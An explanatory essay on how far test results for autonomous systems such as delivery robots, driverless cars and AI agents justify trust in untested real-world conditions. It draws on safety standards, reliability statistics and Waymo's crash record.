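# Can a decision architecture validated in tests be trusted in real-world conditions nobody anticipated?

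## What does it mean to validate a decision architecture?

A decision architecture is the arrangement of models, rules, monitors, fallbacks and people that turns a system's inputs into actions. Driverless cars, medical triage tools, factory schedulers and language-model agents all have one. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues describe a simple example in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026). DAISY, a prototype for emergency departments, applies clinicians' rules to a patient's vital signs, symptoms and personal details, suggests diagnoses and tests, and leaves the judgement to a clinician. Other architectures chain several learned models together and act before anyone has reviewed the output.

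Developers usually evaluate such a system with scenario tests, which put it in situations that the tester chose or built, in simulation or in a controlled physical setting. Live use involves real users, surroundings and consequences. It also involves unanticipated conditions, which are circumstances, or combinations of familiar circumstances, that neither the design nor the tests took into account. How far good test results justify trust in live use depends first on what the testers tested and what they counted as a pass.

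### The parts of the architecture

A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. One evening, a bed is blocking half the corridor.

The robot's inputs are readings from a laser scanner and a camera, a stored map, and an order with a destination and a deadline. Interpretation turns the readings into a description: empty bed, stationary, 1.1 metres free beside it. Prediction uses the description to estimate how long beds usually stay put and where the people nearby will be in a few seconds. A planning program then chooses among options (wait, squeeze past, go round by another floor, return to the pharmacy) by scoring the delay each would cause. Priority rules constrain the choice regardless of the scores. This robot must keep half a metre from people and must stand against the wall when it waits.

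The remaining parts handle problems. A runtime monitor compares the scanner readings with the map and raises a signal if they don't match, or if the robot has made no progress for three minutes. The signal starts the fallback, in which the robot stays by the wall, flashes a light and calls for help. A dispatcher in the pharmacy then looks through the camera and either picks a route or sends a porter.

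Engineers divide the chain in different ways. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of machines that sense and act on the physical world, use five layers: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. For cars, the standards body ISO (2022) uses "driving policy" for the rules about acceptable actions and "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot finish a trip. However the chain is divided, each part works on what the previous part gave it, so, as Khan and colleagues note, uncertainty at one stage spreads to later stages.

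### Why the whole can fail when every part passes

Suppose the engineers test the robot's parts one at a time, and all of them pass. In the corridor, the robot interprets the scene correctly and predicts that the bed will move within three minutes, a prediction that is right nine times in ten. The planner therefore chooses to wait, and the priority rule sends the robot to the wall, which happens to be on the free side of the bed. After three minutes the monitor raises its signal, the fallback keeps the robot where it is, and the dispatcher answers two minutes later, within the agreed time. The gap beside the bed was just wide enough for another bed, but the robot blocks it for those five minutes, and a porter taking a patient to surgery has to turn back.

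Every part met its specification, but no specification covered the width left for other people, because that width depends on the bed, the robot and the waiting rule together.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, regards such cases as a growing class of accident. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that safety emerges from the interactions among components, so losses can occur while every component works as designed. Software in particular rarely breaks. It does what its developers intended, but that behavior turns out to be unsafe where the software runs, usually because they made a wrong assumption about its surroundings or left some state of the world unhandled. Her evidence comes largely from investigations of industrial disasters such as the Texas City refinery explosion, which are good evidence that the pattern exists but weaker evidence of how common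 it is in other kinds of systems.

Testing a learned model on its own also does not show how much power the rest of the system gives to the model's output. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which discusses software that draws up work schedules, distinguishes a learned suggestion that a later program can overwrite from one that later parts of the system must accept, even when the two models score equally well. If the robot's planner treats "the bed will move soon" as a hint, a wrong prediction delays the robot a little. If the prediction makes the planner rule out the detour, the same error leaves the robot stuck. The paper adds that a model's computing time is not the response time of the whole system. A benchmark of the robot's predictor would not include the two minutes the robot spends waiting for a dispatcher.

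In 2023, an error in one part of a driverless car's system made a normally sensible fallback harmful. On October 2, a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by the company Cruise. The car braked hard but still hit the person, then stopped. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over out of traffic, which pulled the person forward. Cruise had planned this response for many collisions, and it makes sense for many of them, but here it was based on the wrong classification. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless units. It later ceased operations, and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its inquiry.

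### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, though everyday speech mixes them up. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, part of the agency's engineering handbook, defines verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as evidence that it accomplishes its purpose in its intended environment. The robot passes verification because it waits by the wall, as its requirements say it shall. It fails validation because the hospital wanted medicines delivered while corridors stayed open, and nobody had written the part about corridors into the requirements.

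NASA's *Product Validation* treats passing verification and then failing validation as a familiar and expensive outcome. To prevent it, the document mainly recommends carefully describing, early on, how people will use the system, and including the future operators in trials whenever possible. A trial with working porters would probably have exposed the problem with the waiting rule within days, but one with engineers standing in for porters might not have, since engineers have no patients to move.

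*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, adopts the international definition, under which validation confirms that the requirements "for a specific intended use or application" have been met. NASA separates validation testing, which concentrates on expected environments, from qualification testing, which includes worst-case loads. Saying that a robot has passed validation is therefore incomplete without specifying the use and the surroundings, and validation does not automatically cover conditions that nobody expected.

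### Three claims that a passed test may support

Suppose the robot passed 200 trials with obstructed corridors. People draw at least three different conclusions from this record, and each requires support that the trials don't provide.

The test record shows only that the robot handled the cases in the test. Even the most modest conclusion, that it will handle them again, assumes that the hospital gets the same software and hardware, that the same situation leads to the same behaviour, and that the trial resembled the situation it stood for. The last assumption is easy to get wrong. Farrell and colleagues report on a robotic arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote down 20 requirements for the arm and ran experiments in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limitations of real hardware. Likewise, a simulated hospital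 floor has whatever grip someone entered, which may differ from that of the real floor.

A second conclusion is that the robot handles new cases from the same mix. This follows only if the 200 trials are a fair sample of that mix. If the engineers staged the trials by day on one floor, the results apply only to those conditions. If they drew them at random from a three-month log of real obstructions, the results also apply to the next obstruction, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of trials grows. NIST asks for test sets "representative of conditions of expected use" for this reason. The mix must also stay the same after testing, since a difference between test situations and those in live use (distribution shift) can make a success rate that was measured correctly in testing wrong for live use.

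A random sample of real operation includes conditions that nobody had listed, in proportion to how often they occur, because sampling does not depend on anyone having thought of them. A staged test includes only the conditions the testers thought of and any that arise by accident.

The strongest conclusion is that the robot handles conditions nobody listed, including those too rare to appear in any sample and those that did not exist when the engineers took the sample. Statistics alone cannot support this conclusion. It also requires a premise about how the robot works, either that the new condition resembles the tested ones in every respect that affects the robot's behaviour, or that the monitor will detect a problem and the fallback will be safe wherever the robot is.

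Both versions fail when a burst pipe covers the corridor floor with two centimetres of water. Every trial took place on dry floors, so success in the trials is no evidence of how the robot will behave when its wheels slip. The scanner beam passes above the water, so the readings match the map, the monitor raises no alarm, and the robot drives into the water.

The third claim is easier to defend if "handles" has a weaker meaning. NIST includes uses "not initially anticipated" under robustness, but in unexpected settings it mainly expects a system to keep potential harm to people low. A robot that halted at the water's edge would meet that standard even if the medicine arrived late. But halting is safe only in some places, as the example of the porter with the surgical patient shows.

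### Intended operating conditions and the unknown hazardous group

No system works everywhere, so developers declare the conditions in which theirs is fit to work. Farrell and colleagues write that a specification usually states which properties are assumed to hold and which the system guarantees in return. The intended operating conditions are the assumptions. For the robot, they might be dry, level floors, corridors at least two metres wide, normal lighting, and staff who have had the half-hour briefing.

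For vehicles, the declared conditions are called the "operational design domain". ISO defines it as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system "is designed to function", and adds that "designed" here means "specified". The conditions can include place, time, weather, and properties of the vehicle itself, such as its speed or what its sensors can perceive. Only the highest of the six levels of driving automation (0 to 5) has an unlimited domain. Declaring the conditions removes many dangers if the system or its operator can tell when those conditions no longer hold. The flooded corridor was outside the robot's declared conditions, but the robot drove in anyway. A declaration also covers only the features its writers thought of, so a situation can meet every declared condition and still be one they never considered.

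ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with vehicles that are dangerous without being broken. An emergency braking system that takes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard has no defective component. It has a limitation, and some circumstance on the road has triggered it. The standard sorts scenarios into four groups, according to whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Someone who knew everything about the hospital could fill in the table for the robot like this:

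| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the designers | A linen trolley beside the wall | A drip stand, whose thin pole the scanner can miss |
| Unknown to the designers | Carol singers across the corridor | Water from a burst pipe |

The designers themselves can fill in only the top row. For a known hazardous scenario, they estimate the risk, change the design and test again. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the checks that the standard recommends here, first on components such as sensing and planning and then on the integrated vehicle. Developers can't work through unknown scenarios one by one, so they must show by statistical testing that the combined risk is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann,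 2024) explains that in practice this means exploring real roads and running fleets of vehicles for a long time. Some driving researchers use the same distinction to separate the two terms from the previous section. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), verification deals with known hazardous scenarios and validation with unknown ones.

The unknown hazardous group is also hard to deal with because nobody knows how big it is. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, found that the standard for SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality") sets the goal of shrinking the group and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but gives no way to measure the number and probability of hazardous scenarios. Counting discoveries does not help much either. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of a group reflects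 how many scenarios it contains, while risk depends on how often they occur and how severe the outcomes are. A team could therefore find and fix problems in a thousand unusual scenarios and still miss the one that poses the most risk.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing the road driving required for validation and found none that could fully replace it. Continental, a car-parts supplier that would have preferred a different answer, funded the work. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It reads the standard as assuming that developers can write complete enough specifications before release.

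The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) ties the word "unknown" to people's prior knowledge of what occurs in operation, so what counts as unknown changes as they learn more. For example, after its accident, Cruise could look for cases in which a pedestrian was lying low in the car's path. The company spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations for comparable situations, then estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

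That condition was rare, but an unanticipated condition need not be. For example, cleaners might wax the hospital's ground-floor corridor every Tuesday night, causing the robot's wheels to slip for an hour afterwards. This would happen 52 times a year and every night porter would know about it, but engineers who worked days might never think of it. The same engineers might put a fire alarm at the top of their list, even if one sounds only once in several years. Khan and colleagues draw the same distinction for weather and traffic, which vary by nature but become a gap in knowledge when developers model them badly or test them too little. Better knowledge can close such a gap, sometimes with little effort, and here the engineers could have learned about the wax by working one Tuesday night.

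## How much can a record without failures prove?

The hospital robot passed 200 trials in obstructed corridors. If its chance of failing at any one obstruction is p and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. A robot that failed one time in twenty would complete 200 trials without failing only about once in 28,000 attempts, so the record all but rules out that failure rate. But a robot that failed one time in a hundred would do so 13% of the time, so it could easily have produced the same record.

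Statisticians conventionally use a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the rate p that would produce no failures in n trials one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the robot, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. If the robot meets 40 obstructions a day, its clean record is compatible with about four failures a week.

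The bound matters more for software with many users. Suppose a language-model agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so at a million uses a day the record is compatible with up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million tasks without a failure.

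The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in 95% or more of such tests. It is not the probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what people had reason to believe about the agent before the test.

### Millions of miles and billions of hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, then n miles without a death give a confidence of C = 1 − R^n that the car is at least that reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars match the 2013 rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles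 per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, since they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to pin down their failure rate, or to show a modest improvement on human drivers:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
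|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring how safe the cars are takes longer as they become safer, because there are fewer failures to count. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. But a large company can drive the distances listed in the columns for injuries and crashes.

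The problem arose much earlier in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

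If an observer with no prior beliefs about a program watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability they should give to it running for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so after a thousand hours without failure, the observer should expect even odds of a thousand more. Even odds of a billion more hours would require a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

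Littlewood and Strigini considered what other evidence could add to testing, such as the track record of the methods that produced the software. If those methods have succeeded n times out of n, an observer who knew nothing about the methods beforehand should put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that very high confidence after a feasible amount of testing requires very strong prior beliefs, and that these beliefs need their own scientific basis.

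### What breaks the calculation

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent live use, and that the system stays the same.

Trials are not independent when they share a cause of success or failure. If the agent's 10,000 tasks were 100 tasks worded 100 ways each, an agent that handled one wording of a task would probably handle the other 99. In the worst case, the test contained only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.03%, and the clean record is compatible with 30,000 failures a day.

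Representative trials are hard to arrange because, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system may crash often at one site and hardly ever at another. Choosing unusually hard scenarios instead, in the hope that live use will be easier than the test, does not produce a failure rate. As Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, the number of scenarios covered, like the size of the unknown hazardous group, leaves out how often each scenario occurs. Scenario tests can support an estimate of risk if testers attach realistic frequencies to the scenarios, which requires data about live use.

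Updates violate the third assumption. Strictly, every change to the software sets n back to zero. An update that repairs one fault can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a system. Successful repairs bring diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. In their data from one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

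Industrial standards use the same assumptions. Betschinske and colleagues note that the worked example for automatic emergency braking in ISO 21448 treats hazardous events as independent and their rate as constant. For more highly automated cars, the same derivation gives test distances too long to drive. A draft of a newer specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars that drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. That amount may be practical, but it does not follow from the statistics.

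### Combining a clean record with prior belief

Strigini later worked on conservative Bayesian inference, a method that lets assessors use what they know before the test without assuming anything more. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars.

The assessor first writes down only the beliefs she can defend. In the main example, she is 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. She is also certain that the rate is no lower than one death in 10^15 miles, since tyres and engines occasionally fail. She might be 90% confident because the car has a simple emergency-stop system, which engineers verified separately, and because similar systems with similar checks turned out well.

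A Bayesian analysis normally also requires specifying how the 90% is spread over the rates below the target, and the 10% over the rates above it. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve for this. The choice matters little when there are many failures to count, but it can determine the answer when there are none.

The assessor then observes n miles without a death, which a car with fatality rate x would produce with probability (1 − x)^n. She considers every complete set of prior beliefs that agrees with her partial ones, and picks the set that leaves her least confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. When nobody has died, this worst case puts the whole 90% exactly at the target, the least safe rate that her optimistic belief allows, and the whole 10% just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is most likely to record no deaths.

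The car at the target would have a 99% chance of driving 69 million clean miles, and the car slightly worse than a human would have a 47% chance. Such a record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely if the car is at the target, which raises the odds that it is from 9:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%. The assessor reaches her goal with a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required. If she starts only 10% confident that the car is at the target, she needs 476 million miles.

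Most of her confidence comes from the prior belief, since the road test only raises it from 90% to 95%. That belief is also hard to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor relying on track record alone would need eight earlier cars, built by the same methods, to have all proved a hundred times safer than human drivers. Showing this for a single car by the 3/n rule would take 27.5 billion miles. Strong verification of the emergency-stop system might justify the belief instead, but it would have to cover the conditions that nobody thought of.

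Conservative Bayesian inference at least makes the assessor's prior belief explicit, so others can dispute it. In this example, though, no amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than the original target. A single death also greatly increases the driving required. After one death, an assessor with the same 90% belief needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about four deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under standard Bayesian inference that starts with every rate equally likely.

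### When the surroundings change

A company that has tested its car in one city will want to count those miles when it moves to another. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles without a failure in city A. How many more it must drive in city B depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no more dangerous for the car than A. If she is certain, it needs none. If she is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million failure-free miles in B. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million that were enough for A.

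The assessor starts from different beliefs about the two cities, which explains that last figure. She had strong reasons to think that the car had met its target in city A, but for city B she believes only that the car is probably no worse there than in A. A very long clean record in A can even weaken the case that the car is safe in B. Such a record makes it likelier that the car is extraordinarily safe in A, and her worst-case beliefs include the possibility that this safety comes from something that B lacks.

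In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work through a milder case, in which the same car in the same city goes from winter to summer. They count scenarios instead of miles, and the claim being assessed is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. For each season, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. She is also 90% confident that summer is no harder than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

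With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor's conservative confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds very little. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Old evidence therefore keeps some of its value after a change, but in this example it loses about seven-eighths, even though the assessor thinks conditions have probably become easier.

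The 90% is again the weak point. A smaller share of adverse scenarios supports it only if the scenarios people listed as adverse are the ones the car handles badly. Summer has less rain and darkness but may have more children on scooters, in which case a car that handles rain well and scooters badly would perform worse in summer.

### When the log leaves things out

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine what happens when a log gives less detail about failures. Their example is a runtime monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and a coarse log records that it failed but not how.

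Knowing the type of failure makes no difference to an assessor's confidence until the monitor fails, but then it makes a very large one. Suppose the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions to recover her earlier confidence. An assessor who does not know the type needs roughly a thousandth as many, even though she uses the same conservative method. Under slightly weaker prior beliefs, the assessor who knows the type can never recover her confidence.

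The prior beliefs leave room for a good monitor that almost never makes one kind of mistake, so if that kind of mistake occurs, it is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. This evidence is lost if the log records failures without their kind. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible breakdown of the failures by kind and using the lowest. They use their figures to illustrate the mathematics and do not tie them to accident rates on the road.

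Even with better logs, when a monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, someone has to reconstruct whether there would have been one without the braking. The decisions may also not be independent, since a car can spend hours in the same easy traffic. In Salako and Muhammad's model, each outcome can depend on the one before, and the assessor has some doubt about independence. As decisions without failures accumulate, her worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A dangerous system would also produce a very long run without failures if it stayed in easy conditions.

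Existing crash records have gaps of this kind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the crash descriptions that operators of automated cars file with NHTSA. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified only 7 of these from the operators' descriptions.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

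When Kalra and Paddock wrote, nobody had logged enough driverless miles to test their argument, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now has. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

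Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of fault. To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, it uses police records and traffic volumes from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police, but does not adjust the rate for serious injuries.

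The 95% reduction rests on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries, while Waymo's cars had 3. Waymo calculates confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events. By that method, 3 observed crashes are compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8, which is 85% to 99% below the expected 58. The 95% figure is therefore imprecise, but chance cannot explain the difference from human drivers.

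The individual cities vary much more in how much they show. The following numbers come from Waymo's published mileage and rates:

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | Recorded | Chance of so few if Waymo were only as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82 million | 32 | 2 | below 0.1% |
| Los Angeles | 67 million | 10 | 0 | below 0.1% |
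| Phoenix | 92 million | 9 | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Austin | 21 million | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 9 million | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but that is strong evidence only in Los Angeles. In an update on data to the end of March, Waymo (2026) presented Atlanta as a clear example of its safety carrying over to new places, partly because human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes there and its cars had none. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. The Atlanta evidence on less severe crashes is stronger because they are more common. Crashes with injuries were 86% below the human rate and crashes that set off an airbag were 94% below it, and both differences were statistically significant.

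Waymo chose the methods and published the results itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where data was limited, the crash rate was 4% higher than for humans. The study therefore confirms a large advantage, especially for injuries, but its size depends on the place and on what counts as a crash.

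### Objections to the comparison

Driverless cars often have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that about half of those in crashes had no passenger. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of driverless-car crashes involved an injury, against 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

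Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. Since crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82% as well, empty seats cannot explain most of the reduction. Jang's 42% describes how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash, so it would be wrong to subtract it from Waymo's figures. But the objection matters for judging the decision architecture, because an injury avoided only because the car was empty benefits the public but isn't evidence of good driving.

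Another complaint is that the human drivers Waymo is compared with are too easy to beat, because they include drunk, tired and distracted people, many in old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on current traffic, for which this is the right group. It also says that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers, and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study does not separate out the drunk drivers.

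Waymo's record is also limited in what it covers. The comparison applies only to surface streets, because the cars have driven too few freeway miles. The cities where they drive get very little snow, and Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day. The cars can also ask a human for help in confusing situations, so the record measures the combined performance of the cars and their remote helpers.

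The record also pools many versions of the software, so the 95% applies to a series of systems and not to the one on the road today. Waymo argues, fairly, that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its cars drive a little over 4 million miles a week. By the 3/n rule, a new version would need about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the human rate, and about 16 months without a death to show that it beats Kalra and Paddock's national death rate. If Waymo updates the software more often than that, no version will have a sufficient record of its own.

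The pooled record of 271 million miles is also too short to support a conclusion about deaths. With one death in the record, Kalra and Paddock's method would require about 435 million miles. Their figure of 275 million, which the total nearly reaches, applies only if nobody has died, and it refers to the national rate on all kinds of roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

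### What a good average can hide

The record is strong evidence that, on surface streets in these cities and over the life of the service, Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than local drivers would have. It is much weaker evidence about any particular situation. In Waymo's own breakdown, the reduction in injury crashes varies by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Those rear-end crashes make up about half of all its injury crashes. The Waymo car was probably in front in most of them, since *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS results, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended only 40% less often.

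Rarer situations can disappear from the statistics. Suppose some arrangement of road, signals and people occurs once in a million miles, and the cars handle it wrongly every time. Over 271 million miles, they would make about 271 mistakes. If one mistake in 200 led to a serious injury, the record would contain one or two serious-injury crashes of this kind, which is consistent with the three that Waymo had. The cars would still be about 95% better than human drivers on average, despite failing every time in that situation. Waymo's failures around school buses and on freeways show that the problem is real.

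Counting crashes would not reveal such a fault until it had hurt several people. An engineer who looked at the 271 mistakes themselves could spot it after the second or third, if the log recorded what the car had done and someone recognised it as wrong.

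## When does a test result carry over to different conditions?

How much a car's good record in one city is worth in a rainier one depends on how the two cities differ.

A model that detects pedestrians in camera images might be tested in one city and then used in a rainier one. More of the images will be dark and blurred, but what counts as a pedestrian will be the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not.

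In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but the model's rates of misses and false alarms stay the same as in the test. Suppose the model misses 1% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of empty images. On a street where one image in 100 contains a pedestrian, 91% of its alarms are correct. On a motorway where one image in 10,000 does, only 9% are correct, so a car that braked at every alarm would usually brake for nothing.

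In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. A flashing green traffic light gives cars turning left priority in Ontario, but in British Columbia it marks a crossing where pedestrians control the light. Engineers can detect covariate shift by comparing images from the two places, but concept shift may not show up in the images, so they also have to find out what the correct answers are.

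### Reweighting familiar conditions

The simplest way to carry a result over is to measure the failure rate separately in each condition, then weight those rates by how often each condition occurs in the new place. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate this with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at any given age in both cities, the researchers can multiply the effect in each age group by that group's share of New York's population and add up the results. For failures, the same transport formula is:

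new failure rate = sum over all conditions of (failure rate in the condition × new frequency of the condition)

Suppose a car fails on 0.1% of trips in dry weather and 2% of trips in rain. Where it rains on 5% of trips, the car fails on 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195% of all trips. Where it rains on 40% of trips, it fails on 0.86%, more than four times as often, even though its failure rate in each kind of weather is the same.

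The failure rate within each condition must be the same in the new city as in the tests. If the new city has heavier rain, in which the car fails on 4% of trips, the overall failure rate is 1.66%. Dividing rain into drizzle and downpour would correct the calculation, but only if the testers suspected that intensity mattered and recorded it.

A subtler problem arises when testers record a stand-in for a condition instead of the condition itself. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles trial recorded people's language skills instead of their age. For the car, suppose the log records whether the wipers were on, and that they run on 5% of trips in the old city and 40% in the new one. If it rains more in the new city, the failure rate will rise to 0.86%. If the weather is the same but the new cars' wipers start at the first trace of moisture, it will stay at 0.195%. The wiper figures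 are the same in both cases, so predicting the failure rate requires knowing why wiper use went up. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion". They also complain that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Anyone who uses their formula has to state which rates she assumes to be constant.

The new frequencies must be those that hold once the system is running, because the system itself can change them. If a hospital buys twenty delivery robots that wait by the wall when blocked, its corridors will be crowded more often than before. Pearl and Bareinboim analyze a similar case, in which a treatment changes the marker that researchers use to group patients, and show that the weights must then come from the population under treatment.

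Reweighting also magnifies uncertainty about conditions that the test rarely covered. In 1,000 test trips with 5% rain, only 50 are rainy. One failure in those 50 is compatible with a true failure rate in rain between 0.05% and 10.6%. That uncertainty hardly matters in the old city, where the overall failure rate is still between 0.1% and 0.6%, but in the new city the overall rate could be as high as 4.3%.

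A result from simulation carries over only if the car fails as often in simulated rain, for example, as in real rain. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Testers gain false confidence if the car fails less often in simulation than on the road, and engineers look for faults the real car doesn't have if it fails more often. Both problems occur, since only some failures found in simulation recur on physical vehicles, and different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. About three-quarters of the studies try to narrow the gap, often by making scenes or sensor images more realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a more realistic image does not establish that the car would pass and fail the same tests on the road.

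The formula also carries over results only for the outcome that someone recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) collects cases where that outcome is a proxy for the one people care about, such as re-arrest for reoffending, or a supervisor's review for job performance. A tool could predict re-arrest just as accurately in a city where the police make more arrests, but be a worse guide to reoffending there.

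### Conditions missing from the test

Testers can't reweight results to account for a condition they never tested, because they have no failure rate for it. Suppose 1% of live use happens in untested conditions, and the failure rate in the other 99% is exactly 0.195%. The overall failure rate is 0.193% if the system never fails in the untested conditions and 1.193% if it always does. More tests in familiar conditions cannot narrow this range.

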